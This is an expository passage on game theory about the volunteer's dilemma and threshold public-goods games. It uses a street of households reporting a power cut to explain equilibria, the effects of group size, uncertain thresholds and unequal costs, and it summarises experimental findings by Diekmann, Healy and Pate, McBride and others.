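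In the street example, the model leads to the same 16.4% share of callers. If only 10% are callers, a quiet household in a group of ten gets about 0.61 on average, less than a caller's 0.8, so callers become more common. If 30% are callers, a quiet household gets 0.96, so their share falls. The abstract of *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* describes a similar result in biology, where cheats can invade a population of cooperators but end up in a stable mixture with them.

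This reply works for microbes, or for people who repeatedly meet new partners and copy whatever succeeds. It is less convincing for ten households that face the same neighbours at every power cut. If one household calls slightly more often, the others have a reason to call less, which gives that household a stronger reason to call, so it may gradually become the regular caller. Harrington acknowledged that his paper did not explain how people's behaviour and beliefs would come to match the equilibrium. He claimed only that less help in larger groups is consistent with rational choice and accurate beliefs.

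The symmetric equilibrium predicts that in larger groups, each person is less likely to volunteer and the group is more likely to fail. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), laboratory experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second.

### Guha on players who fear the worst

The derivation also assumes that a household values a sure 0.8 and a gamble worth 0.8 on average equally. Many people dislike gambles, especially when they do not know the odds. Economists call the added dislike of unknown odds *ambiguity aversion*. Calling has a certain result, while the result of staying quiet depends on other people. If the two options are otherwise equally good, even a slight dislike of unknown odds will lead a household to call.

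A mild aversion that everyone shares increases volunteering but does not reverse the effect of group size. If every household acted as though silence from all its neighbours were twice as likely as it is, p on the street of ten would rise from 0.16 to 0.23, and the chance of failure would fall from 17% to 8%. That chance would still grow with the number of households, approaching 10% rather than the 20% it approaches without the aversion.

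Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, gets the opposite result by assuming that people differ. A fraction α of the group consider only the worst case, in which nobody else volunteers, so they always volunteer. The rest maximise their average payoff and know roughly how common the first type is. Guha wanted to explain why large groups in experiments nearly always get the good, a finding that Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, had attributed to random noise in people's choices.

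In a small group, the ordinary players volunteer less than they would in the standard equilibrium, because a fearful player may volunteer instead. In a large enough group, they never volunteer, and the fearful players provide the good. In Guha's main example, c is 0.1 and one person in five is fearful. The chance of failure rises from about 0.9% in a pair to 3% in a group of four, then falls to zero in groups of five or more.

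The drop to zero depends on a shortcut. Guha treats α × n as the chance that a group contains a fearful player, which makes it 100% for a group of five. That would be right if every group of five contained exactly one. If chance decides who is in the group, one group of five in three contains none, because 0.8^5 is about 0.33. The model then gives different figures:

| Group size (c = 0.1) | Failure if all players are ordinary | Failure in Guha's model | Failure if groups form at random |
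|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.089 | 0 | 0.012 |

In random groups of up to eleven, the fearful players make no difference, because the ordinary players volunteer less often, by just enough to cancel out the extra volunteers they expect. In groups of twelve or more, the ordinary players have already stopped volunteering, so each additional member only makes the group more likely to contain a fearful player. Guha's central claim still holds, since failure eventually becomes rare as groups grow, but this happens later and more gradually than in the original model. The mechanism is Oliver and Marwell's sampling argument, applied to people who will act whether or not others might.

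Mistaken beliefs can make failure much more likely. If ordinary players think 20% of people are fearful when the true figure is 10%, they leave the work to volunteers who may not be there. In Guha's calculation, a group of six then fails 40% of the time. With random groups, the failure rate reaches 28% at twelve members, compared with about 8% if everyone were ordinary.

People who enjoy helping would produce a similar pattern, since they too volunteer whatever the group's size. Guha separates the two explanations by the effect of cost. A person who helps for pleasure stops once the cost exceeds the pleasure, whereas a fearful player keeps volunteering as long as the good is worth more than the cost. The motives are hard to distinguish from choices in the ordinary game. Villiger, Ullrich and Krueger (2023) observe in *The Role of Certainty in a Two-Person Volunteer's Dilemma* that the helpful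 option in that game is also the one with a certain outcome.

The effect of fearful households depends on how common they are, and Guha's evidence on this is weak. The studies that Guha cites put the share of people with maximin preferences between about 5% and 60%. But several measured how people divide money among others, where "maximin" means caring most about whoever gets least. Someone can care about the poorest person in a group without expecting the worst from the neighbours. If the true share is 5%, fearful households on a street with a call cost of 0.2 make a difference only when at least 33 households share the cable. With a hundred households, they would cut the chance that nobody calls from about 20% to 0.6%.

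## When several contributors are needed

A household that considers only the worst case always calls when one call is enough, but never calls if the company waits for a second call, because in the worst case nobody else calls and the household loses 0.2 without any benefit. The same is true for any threshold above one.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed games of this kind. In their basic version, everyone decides at the same time, every contribution has the same known cost, and contributors get nothing back if the group falls short of the threshold. Most of this section concerns thresholds (k) above one and below the group size (n), so 1 < k < n.

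Suppose that a side street has four households and that the company sends a crew after the second call, so n = 4 and k = 2. With c = 0.2, one household's payoffs are:

| Two calls needed | No other household calls | Exactly one other calls | Two or three others call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do not call | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A household can now waste a call in two ways. In the terms of McBride (2004), *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, it contributes to a "lost cause" if too few others call (first column), and it is "redundant" if enough others call without it (last column). Only redundancy can happen in the volunteer's dilemma, where one call is enough. McBride notes that risk aversion makes people worry less about redundancy and more about lost causes. A redundant caller loses 0.2 but has the power back, while a caller in a lost cause loses 0.2 and still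 has no power.

If nobody calls, no household can gain by calling alone, so silence is an equilibrium. Exactly two households calling is also an equilibrium, because either caller would drop from 0.8 to 0 by staying quiet, and either of the others would drop from 1 to 0.8 by calling. The side street has six equilibria of this kind, one for each possible pair, and a street of ten that needs three calls has 120. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium. As in the volunteer's dilemma, though, households with nothing to distinguish them have no way to settle who will call.

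### Two solutions instead of one

Suppose again that every household calls with the same probability p. A household is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the n − 1 others call, and the chance of this is

C(n−1, k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(n−k)

The first factor is the number of ways to choose k − 1 households from the other n − 1. The second is the chance that all of those households call, and the third is the chance that none of the rest do. For the side street, the formula gives 3p(1 − p)².

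In the volunteer's dilemma, the chance of being pivotal only falls as p rises, so it equals the cost at a single value of p. When several calls are needed, the chance rises and then falls, because one call is too few if p is 0 and one more is redundant if p is 1. The chance peaks at p = (k − 1)/(n − 1), where the others make k − 1 calls on average. On the side street, it peaks at about 0.44, when p = 1/3.

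Households randomise in equilibrium only if the chance of being pivotal equals c. There are two solutions if c is below the peak, one on each side of it. There is one if c equals the peak and none if c is higher. With c = 0.5, for example, the only symmetric equilibrium on the side street is for no one to call, even though any two households that could count on each other to call would each gain 0.5.

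With c = 0.2, the two solutions are:

| Side street (n = 4, k = 2, c = 0.2) | Lower solution | Upper solution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given household calls (p) | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Chance that a call is a lost cause | 78% | 3% |
| Chance that a call is pivotal | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that a call is redundant | 2% | 77% |
| Success probability | 3% | 91% |
| Average payoff | 0.02 | 0.77 |

In both equilibria, four calls in five make no difference. In the lower one, this is nearly always because too few neighbours call, and in the upper one, because too many do.

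If the company needed only one call, the four households would get the repair 88% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. Needing a second call raises this to 91%, because the households make 2.8 calls on average instead of 1.7, but their average payoff falls from 0.80 to 0.77. Even at the upper solution, they call less often than would be best for them as a group. Their average payoff would be highest, at 0.82, if they all called with probability p = 0.86, which would bring the crew 99% of the time.

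### Critical mass

The lower solution matters mainly as a tipping point. Suppose each household expects each neighbour to call with probability 5%. Its chance of being pivotal is then about 14%, less than the 20% that would justify a call, so it stays quiet. As the others reason the same way, calling dies out. If each expects 10% instead, the chance of being pivotal is 24%, so calling is worthwhile and becomes more common until p reaches 0.69. Above that, a call is too likely to be redundant, and p falls back.

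Silence and the upper solution are therefore *stable*: a group pushed slightly away from either returns to it. The lower solution is unstable. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) derives this from how the gain from contributing changes with the number of other contributors. The gain is negative when fewer than k − 1 others contribute, positive when exactly k − 1 do, and negative again when more do. The change from negative to positive produces the unstable solution, and the change back to negative produces the stable upper one. In the volunteer's dilemma the first change is missing, so there is no unstable point and the only symmetric equilibrium is stable.

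A group of this kind needs a *critical mass* of expected contributors, but no particular number of people has to go first. On the side street, calling is worthwhile once a household expects more than about 0.24 calls in total from its three neighbours. On the original street of ten, if the company waits for three calls, the tipping point is p = 0.11, or about one expected call from nine neighbours, which is fewer than the two calls from others needed to make a household pivotal. The tipping point is always below k − 1 expected calls, because a household can gamble on more neighbours calling than average.

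The gamble is attractive only when the cost of calling is low. If that cost doubles to 0.4 on the side street, the tipping point rises from 8% to 22%, the upper solution falls to p = 0.46, and the success probability falls to 63%.

One dependable household is enough to remove the equilibrium in which nobody on the side street calls. If everyone knows that a certain neighbour always calls, the other three need only one more call, so they face a volunteer's dilemma. Each of them calls with a probability of 0.55, and the crew comes 91% of the time. The dependable household also has reason to keep calling, since there is a 33% chance that its call decides whether the crew comes. Its average payoff is 0.71, compared with 0.80 for each of the others.

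The account of rising and falling expectations assumes that people adjust over time, and McBride models this adjustment in two ways. In one, players repeatedly make small changes towards whatever would have left them better off last time. The other is a population model like the replicator dynamic, in which the more successful type spreads. Neither describes four households facing their first power cut, because they have no earlier evening to learn from. The theory also does not predict on which side of the tipping point their expectations will begin.

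### From one contributor to everyone

On the street of ten, with a cost of 0.2, a change in the number of calls required has these effects:

| Calls needed (k) | Tipping point | Best equilibrium p | Success probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.16 | 83% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 79% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 77% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 77% | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 84% | 0.69 |
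| 9 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 97% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1 | 100% | 0.80 |

Requiring more calls does not always leave the street worse off. In the best symmetric equilibrium, the probability of success is lowest when the threshold is in the middle of its range, and it rises at higher thresholds. When p is near one half, the number of calls varies a lot from evening to evening and often falls short of the threshold. When nine calls are needed, almost everyone calls every time, and the street still succeeds if one person fails to call.

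The tipping point rises with the threshold. With a threshold of two, a household should call if it thinks each neighbour is at least 3% likely to call, but with a threshold of nine, that figure rises to 73%. A group whose members trust each other to call can therefore do very well with a high threshold, but if they have only moderate trust, nobody ends up calling.

When k = n, no contribution can be redundant, so the only reason to hold back is the risk that someone else won't contribute. The chance of being pivotal is p^(n−1), which rises until p = 1 instead of peaking at a lower value of p. It equals the cost only at p = c^(1/(n−1)), and that solution is unstable. Everyone contributing and nobody contributing are both stable. This is the *stag hunt*, named after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them take part.

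When every household must call, the game mirrors the volunteer's dilemma. If one call is enough, each of ten households stays quiet with a probability of 0.84 in equilibrium. If all ten must call, each household has to expect every other household to call with a probability of at least 0.84 for calling to be worthwhile. This is harder in a larger group, because the required probability rises from 20% with two households to more than 98% with a hundred.

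### Larger groups with the same threshold

In the volunteer's dilemma, a larger group succeeds less often, but its members' average payoff stays the same. For higher thresholds, the effect of group size is harder to work out because the equilibrium condition usually has no simple solution for p. Hindriks and Pancs (2002) concluded that the effect of group size on success was indeterminate.

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, settled it for the best symmetric equilibrium. They kept k and c fixed and proved that each additional member lowers the probability of contributing, the success probability and the average payoff. With k = 6 and c = 0.2, the equilibrium condition gives:

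| Group size (n) | Best equilibrium p | Success probability | Average payoff | Chance that a contribution is a lost cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.96 | 97% | 0.78 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 80% | 0.66 | 14% |
| 15 | 0.41 | 63% | 0.55 | 25% |
| 22 | 0.25 | 47% | 0.42 | 38% |
| 23 | 0 | 0% | 0 | – |

The last column shows why the payoff falls here but not in the volunteer's dilemma. One volunteer is enough to guarantee the good, but when six people are needed, a contributor gets it only if at least five others also contribute. In a group of seven, almost everyone contributes almost every time. In a group of 22, an average of 5.4 people contribute, which is fewer than the six needed, and the number varies much more from one occasion to the next.

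The collapse at 23 occurs because the highest possible chance of being pivotal falls as the group grows. A contribution is worth its cost only if that chance is at least 20%. With 22 members the peak is just over 20%, so two solutions remain, at p = 0.23 and p = 0.25. With 23 members it is just under 20%, and the only symmetric equilibrium is for no one to contribute. A group that had been succeeding nearly half the time would never succeed after admitting one more member. Real groups are unlikely to collapse at so exact a size, since their members do not all have identical costs or know them so precisely, but the model does imply that a decline can end in sudden collapse.

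Cheap contributions prevent the collapse. As n increases, the peak sinks towards a floor above zero. If c is no higher than this floor, a group of any size has an equilibrium in which people contribute. Nöldeke and Peña express the floor with the Poisson distribution, which describes how many people act when a great many could and each is very unlikely to:

floor = (k − 1)^(k−1) × e^(−(k−1)) / (k − 1)!

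This is about 0.37 for a threshold of two, 0.27 for three, 0.18 for six and 0.04 for 101. So a cost of 0.2 is low enough for two contributors to be found in a group of any size, but slightly too high for six.

As the group grows, each person's probability of contributing tends to zero, but there are more people who might contribute. Where the cost is below the floor, the success probability therefore tends to a positive limit. Palfrey and Rosenthal had written that mixed-strategy equilibria "disappear" as the number of players grows, which is true of each person's probability of contributing but not of the success probability. With k = 2 and c = 0.2, success falls from 91% in a group of four to 79% in a group of ten and 73% in a group of a hundred, but never below about 72%.

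Larger groups can have more contributors on average and still succeed less often. Nöldeke and Peña found that once a group is large, the average number of contributors rises with group size if the cost of contributing, c, is low enough. When two contributors are needed, c must be below about 0.11. At c = 0.05, a group of four averages 3.4 contributors and succeeds 99% of the time, while a very large group averages 4.5 and succeeds 94% of the time. Each member of the larger group is less likely to contribute, so the number of contributors varies more and falls below two more often.

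At the lower solution, each person still contributes less often as the group grows, but the average payoff rises instead of falling. With k = 6 and c = 0.2, it rises from 0.05 in a group of seven to 0.35 in a group of 22, just before the two solutions meet and vanish. The success probability at the lower solution can rise or fall. Hindriks and Pancs were therefore right about this solution, but it is a poor guide to behaviour because any small change in expectations would lead the group away from it. Nöldeke and Peña concentrate on the upper solution partly for this reason and partly because it is the most a group can achieve without assigning roles.

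Nöldeke and Peña regard the results as support for Olson's claim that larger groups further their common interests less. That support is conditional, because the model treats every member as identical. A bigger group is therefore no more likely to include somebody unusually willing, which was the source of Oliver and Marwell's advantage of numbers. Private costs, or a threshold that grows with the group, can also change the effect of group size. They also acknowledge that their assumption of interchangeable members fails when the same people meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's past actions. Still, the proof shows that the free-rider's reasoning alone is enough to make larger groups less successful if nothing but their size changes.

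### When nobody knows the threshold

The households on a real street would probably not know how many calls the company waits for, just as people who petition a local council seldom know how many signatures they need. McBride showed that this uncertainty can encourage or discourage contributors, depending on the cost of contributing.

The rule for a single household is the same as before, but its call is now pivotal only if the unknown threshold is exactly one more than the unknown number of other callers. Suppose five households know that the threshold is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4. If three of them are sure to call, a fourth call is pivotal only when the threshold is 4, which has a probability of one third, so the call is worth making if c is below 0.33. A fifth call is not worth making, because the threshold is never 5.

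McBride (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, compares three cases with the same average threshold. If the households settle on who calls, the largest number of callers in equilibrium is:

| Possible thresholds, all equally likely | c = 0.45 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Greater uncertainty about how many calls are needed makes each call less likely to be pivotal at the number of callers that used to be exactly right, and more likely to be pivotal at numbers that used to be certainly too high. When the cost of calling is low, even a small chance that one more call will be needed justifies making it, so contributions rise. When the cost is high, no single call is likely enough to matter, and contributions collapse. At a cost of 0.3, a little uncertainty raises the number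 of callers from three to four, and more uncertainty reduces it to zero.

In the bottom row of the table, every threshold from 1 to 5 is equally likely, so each call raises the chance of a repair by 20 percentage points, however many others call. The threshold game then becomes the lantern game. Each call is worth 0.2 to the caller, so calling is the dominant strategy at a cost of 0.15 and not calling is dominant at 0.3. At the lower cost, the uncertainty removes the equilibrium in which nobody calls, because a single call might be enough to get the repair.

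Contributions can increase and still be too few to provide the good. When the threshold could be 2, 3 or 4 and each call costs 0.45, nobody calls, although four calls would cost the street 1.8 in total and bring it a benefit of 5. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (Nitzan and Romano, 1990) had already shown that enough uncertainty about a good's cost leaves it underprovided in every equilibrium, and that for some kinds of uncertainty even the slightest amount is enough. McBride concludes that a group whose members value the good highly may be better off not finding out the threshold, because its contributions could fall if it did.

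To test the prediction, McBride recruited students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each of about 30 rounds, the computer put them into new groups of five and gave each student one token to keep or spend. If enough members spent their tokens, everyone in the group received the same benefit, worth three tokens in some sessions and six in others. Before choosing, the students estimated how many of the others would spend, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

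With the less valuable good, changing from a known threshold of 3 to a range of 1 to 5 was predicted to cut the number of contributors from three to zero. The average from the eighth round on fell only from 2.67 to 2.30. With the more valuable good, contributions were predicted to rise from three to four and then to five as the range widened, but the averages were 3.43, 3.45 and 3.56. All these changes are in the predicted direction but small. In the seven sessions where the range changed halfway through, contributions moved as predicted in four and the opposite way in three.

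Under the widest range, misjudging other people cannot explain why the prediction did so badly. A student there had a 20% chance of being pivotal whatever the others did, so the best choice did not depend on beliefs about them. With the less valuable good, nobody should have contributed, but half of the decisions were contributions. When the good was more valuable, 30% of the decisions were refusals, even though everybody should have contributed.

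The students did contribute more often when their estimates implied a higher chance of being pivotal relative to the cost. The likelihood rose from a little under one half to about three quarters, whereas the theory requires a jump from never to always. Such a gradual response also makes the tipping points in the earlier calculations less sharp. If about half of a group contributes even when the expected benefit is less than the cost, silence is not a stable outcome, and a critical mass may be present from the start.

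Other experiments have found more harm from uncertainty. In *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds*, groups always provided the good when they knew the threshold. Uncertainty made their contributions more erratic and generally led to worse results, most of all when players did not know the odds of each possible threshold. McBride cites a 2001 experiment by Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport in which wider uncertainty could raise contributions when the average threshold was low but reduced them when it was high.

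## Unequal costs and hidden willingness

Calling is more trouble for some households than for others. One has the company's number on the fridge, while another would have to go out in the dark to borrow a phone. Suppose two households share a cable and one call is enough to get it repaired. The repair is worth 1 to each household, and calling costs one of them 0.2 and the other 0.4. Unequal benefits would work the same way, because only the ratio of cost to benefit matters.

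### When everyone knows who minds least

If both households know both costs, either of them calling alone is an equilibrium. There is also a mixed one. As with equal costs, a household randomises only if the chance that the other stays quiet equals its own cost. The cheaper household is indifferent if the dearer one stays quiet 20% of the time, and the dearer household is indifferent if the cheaper one stays quiet 40% of the time. So:

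dearer household calls with probability 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

cheaper household calls with probability 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

The household with the higher cost of calling calls more often. If the other household's cost fell to 0.05, that household would still call 60% of the time, but its neighbour would call 95% of the time instead of 80%. Each household's probability of calling depends only on the other's cost, because it is the probability that leaves the other indifferent between calling and not calling.

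In 1993, Diekmann worked out the general case. With v = 1, household i stays quiet with probability

(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/(n−1)) / cᵢ

The product is the same for everybody, so dividing it by a smaller cost gives a higher chance of silence. If four households have a cost of 0.5 and a fifth has a cost of 0.4, the four stay quiet 80% of the time and the fifth 99% of the time. If the costs differ too much, the formula gives somebody a probability above 1, and no equilibrium exists in which everyone randomises. Diekmann called the result paradoxical and illustrated it with three bystanders who see someone drowning. Only one can swim, but in the mixed equilibrium the other two jump in.

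The mixed equilibrium is also the worst of the three for the two households together:

| Equilibrium | Cheaper household's payoff | Dearer household's payoff | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper household calls | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Dearer household calls | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both randomise | 0.8 | 0.6 | 8% |

The first row is the most plausible. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who cannot talk often coordinate on whichever solution stands out. Here the difference in cost makes one household stand out, whereas none would if the households were identical.

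The 60% and 80% figures make more sense as levels of confidence than as predictions of behaviour. The household with the lower cost of calling should leave the call to its neighbour only if it thinks the neighbour is more than 80% likely to call, while the household with the higher cost needs to be only 60% sure. If each initially thinks the other is 70% likely to call, the lower-cost household calls and the higher-cost one doesn't, and both then have reason to continue doing so.

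John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of equilibrium selection gives the same answer through *risk dominance*, which here favours the equilibrium with the larger product of the households' losses from deviating alone. If the lower-cost household is the caller, it would lose 0.8 by not calling and its neighbour would lose 0.4 by calling too, giving a product of 0.32. If the higher-cost household is the caller, the losses are 0.6 and 0.2, giving a product of 0.12. Diekmann reports a proof sketch by Selten that extends the result to groups with one low-cost contributor and any number of others who share the same higher cost.

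### Experiments with unequal costs

To set the two predictions against each other, Diekmann recruited 328 students in a cafeteria at the University of Mannheim and gave each of them one version of the game on a questionnaire. The good was worth 100 points, and the rules promised a tenth of a German mark per point. Diekmann did not actually match the students with partners. The analysis covers the 301 who could work out their own payoffs correctly, or about 30 per version. For pairs, with costs as a fraction of the benefit, the results were:

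| Own cost | Partner's cost | Volunteering in the mixed equilibrium | Volunteering observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 84% |

Contrary to the mixed equilibrium, the students left volunteering mostly to the player with the lower cost, and this pattern was clearer when the gap in costs was wider. The predicted failure rate was still nearly right. With costs of 0.2 and 0.8, the mixed equilibrium predicts that 16% of pairs would have no volunteer, and the observed rates imply 15%. But because the lower-cost player volunteered more often, the students' choices imply an average cost per pair of only 0.22, compared with 0.68 in the mixed equilibrium.

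The results for groups of five were less clear. A player with a cost of 0.4 among four with costs of 0.5 volunteered 30% of the time, hardly more than the 28% in groups where everyone's cost was 0.5. The four higher-cost players in the mixed groups volunteered 56% of the time, although they had more reason to hold back. Diekmann suspected a fluke. The gap in costs was also small, and in pairs the same gap had produced the weakest effect. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, a later study by Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, found that players do not always settle on the equilibrium in which the player with the lower cost volunteers, even when it is risk dominant.

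Better evidence comes from *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment* (Healy and Pate, 2018), in which 144 undergraduates at Loyola Marymount University played for real money with real partners. Each student played 24 rounds in groups of two or six, with new partners every round. The good was worth $1, and volunteering cost either $0.20 or $0.60. Groups of six had either equal costs or three members at each cost. In half of the sessions, students knew which costs were present in their group. For unequal groups, Healy and Pate based their prediction on the equilibrium in which only low-cost players volunteer. In a group of six, the three low-cost players then face a volunteer's dilemma among themselves.

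| Own cost | Group's costs | Pairs: predicted | Pairs: observed | Sixes: predicted | Sixes: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | All $0.20 | 80% | 51% | 28% | 26% |
| $0.60 | All $0.60 | 40% | 37% | 10% | 21% |
| $0.20 | Unequal | 100% | 92% | 55% | 53% |
| $0.60 | Unequal | 0% | 16% | 0% | 7% |

These rates imply that a pair with unequal costs fails about 7% of the time, while a pair with two low costs fails 24% of the time. In groups of six, the failure rates are 8% and 17%. Replacing a low-cost player with a high-cost one therefore makes the group more likely to get the good, because the players can tell who ought to act. *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma* (Healy and Pate, 2009), an earlier report of the experiment, gives the payoff without a volunteer as $0.20 rather than zero. That would lower the predicted volunteering rate for two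 high-cost players from 40% to 25% but not change who should volunteer in an unequal pair.

### When only the household knows its own cost

The player whom everyone expects to act gets the lowest payoff in the group, so a household with a low cost of calling would be better off if its neighbours didn't know this. Neighbours often can't know each other's costs. Suppose each household sees only its own, and every cost from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The repair is now worth v = 0.5, so half of all households would not call even if they were certain that nobody else would.

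Every household has the same chance of being pivotal, so if calling is worthwhile at a cost of 0.1, it is also worthwhile at 0.05. In equilibrium, households with costs below some cut-off call and those with costs above it don't. They don't need to randomize, because the differences in cost make each household unpredictable to the others. This removes the weakness of the mixed equilibrium, in which a household has no reason to call with exactly the right probability.

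A household whose cost is exactly at the cut-off, ĉ, is indifferent:

ĉ = v × (1 − ĉ)^(n−1)

With these costs, ĉ is also the probability that a given household calls, so (1 − ĉ)^(n−1) is the chance that all the others stay quiet. For two households, the equation is ĉ = 0.5 × (1 − ĉ), which gives ĉ = 1/3. Nobody calls if both costs are above 1/3. The chance of that is (2/3)², or 44%, so the pair succeeds 56% of the time. For larger groups:

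| Households (n) | Cut-off cost | Average number of calls | Success probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.67 | 56% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 1.35 | 77% | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 2.85 | 94% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 4.67 | 99% | 0.50 |

With identical households, the chance of success fell as the group grew. Here it rises, even though the temptation to free-ride is just as strong. A household with a cost of 0.2 would call if it had one neighbour, but with nine it leaves the call to somebody else. Success becomes more likely because a large group nearly always contains a household whose cost is close to zero. On average, the lowest cost in the group is 1/3 with two households, 1/11 with ten and 1/101 with a hundred.

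The chance that nobody calls is (ĉ/v)^(n/(n−1)), the same formula as for identical households but with the cut-off ĉ in place of the common cost. The common cost stays the same as the number of households grows, but when costs range down to zero, the cut-off keeps falling, and so does the chance that nobody calls.

Variety alone is not enough, though. In the next table, the average cost is always 0.25 and the good is worth 1, and only the spread of costs differs:

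| Costs | Success, n = 2 | Success, n = 10 | Success, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.25 | 94% | 79% | 75% |
| Anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3 | 93% | 82% | 80% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.5 | 89% | 91% | 98% |

If nobody's cost is below 0.2, the cut-off cannot fall below 0.2, and a fifth of very large groups still fail. However, *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2025) proves that when costs are private, the average payoff per member always rises with group size, even when the success probability falls. In the middle row, a household with a cost of 0.3 never calls in a pair or in a group of a hundred, so its expected payoff is the chance that somebody else calls, which is 0.73 in the pair and 0.80 in the larger group. The 0.73 is lower than the pair's 93% success probability because the 93% is an average over all possible costs, while a household that never calls has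 only its one neighbour to rely on.

In the other half of their sessions, Healy and Pate told students their own cost but only the odds for everyone else's. Overall volunteering rose from 37.5% to 46.5%, but the groups were no better off, because more of the volunteers duplicated each other's work. Low-cost players volunteered 78% of the time in pairs and 60% in groups of six, while high-cost players volunteered 36% and 11% of the time, respectively. Nobody volunteered in 21% of pairs and 18% of groups of six, compared with predicted rates of 25% and 30%.

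Low-cost players in groups of six volunteered at a rate of 60%, well above the equilibrium prediction of about 42%. The 55% prediction for these players was too high because it treated the other five costs as independent of the player's own, when the rules guaranteed that at least two of the others had the same cost. The experiment also provides little evidence about the rise in success with group size, since its lowest cost was a fifth of the benefit and no player could act almost for free.

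### When larger groups need more contributors

The same reasoning works for higher thresholds. A member contributes if their cost is below

ĉ = v × chance that exactly k − 1 of the n − 1 others contribute

Suppose that the good needs six contributors, with v = 0.5 and costs ranging from 0 to 1, as before. In a group of 50 or fewer, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. In the best equilibrium, a group of a hundred succeeds 69% of the time and a group of a thousand about 96% of the time. By contrast, in Nöldeke and Peña's model, where everyone's cost was the same, six contributors could be too many to expect from a large group.

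But larger groups often need more contributors. A petition may need signatures from a fixed share of residents, and a strike may fail unless a tenth of the workforce joins. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) examines how fast the threshold k can grow with group size n before the advantage of numbers disappears. It studies unorganised groups whose members decide separately and whose costs can be arbitrarily close to zero. If k grows more slowly than n^(2/3), there is an equilibrium in which the probability of success tends to one. If k grows faster than n^(2/3), nobody contributes once the group is large enough. This holds whatever the distribution of costs.

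The exponent comes from comparing the contributions that a group needs with those that its members have reason to make:

1. To reach the threshold, a share of about k/n of the group must contribute.
2. In a large group, only people with costs near zero contribute, so the share who do is roughly proportional to the cut-off. The cut-off, in turn, is proportional to the chance of being pivotal.
3. If about k people contribute on average, the actual number typically varies by about √k in either direction. The chance of hitting any one number exactly, such as k − 1, is therefore at most roughly proportional to 1/√k.
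4. So k/n can be no larger than some constant divided by √k. Rearranged, k can be no larger than a constant times n^(2/3).

A higher threshold thus does harm in two ways, by requiring a larger share of the group to contribute and by making each contributor less likely to be pivotal.

The theorem is about rates of growth, and n^(2/3) is not itself a limit on what a particular group can manage. That limit also depends on the constant, which reflects the value of the good and how common low costs are. For v = 0.5 and costs anywhere from 0 to 1, it works out as follows:

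| Group size (n) | n^(2/3) | Highest threshold at which anyone contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 464 | 160 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 3,400 |

A group of a thousand that needs 35 contributors can succeed about half the time, but if it needs 36, nobody contributes. A threshold that grows too fast may do no harm while the group is small. In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, the good is worth 0.8 and the threshold for a group of n members is 0.2 × n^0.85. Small groups can succeed, and contributions stop only when the group reaches about 200 members.

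The theorem's negative half is stronger than its positive half, because it rules out success in every symmetric equilibrium, while the positive half shows only that a successful equilibrium exists. Whenever k is above one, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. The positive half also requires enough people with costs near zero. If a fixed proportion of people enjoyed contributing, success would be possible for any threshold that grows more slowly than the group. Battaglini and Palfrey show that asking for volunteers before anyone acts helps groups of any finite size, though it does not change the n^(2/3) boundary.

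### A few strongly interested members

People also differ in how much they can contribute. Oliver and Marwell argued that a larger group may need fewer contributors than a small one. Their sampling argument, that a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to supply the good alone, is a special case of this claim.

Suppose that the users of a computer centre want a $125 program that all of them could use, and that the average user would give $5. If everyone would give exactly $5, it takes 25 people to buy the program, however many users there are. If some would give more than others, the most generous can cover the price between them, and a larger centre has more of these people. Oliver and Marwell calculated the smallest number of contributors for two distributions with the same $5 average:

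| Users | Everyone would give $5 | Most would give $4 to $6 | A few would give far more than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 |

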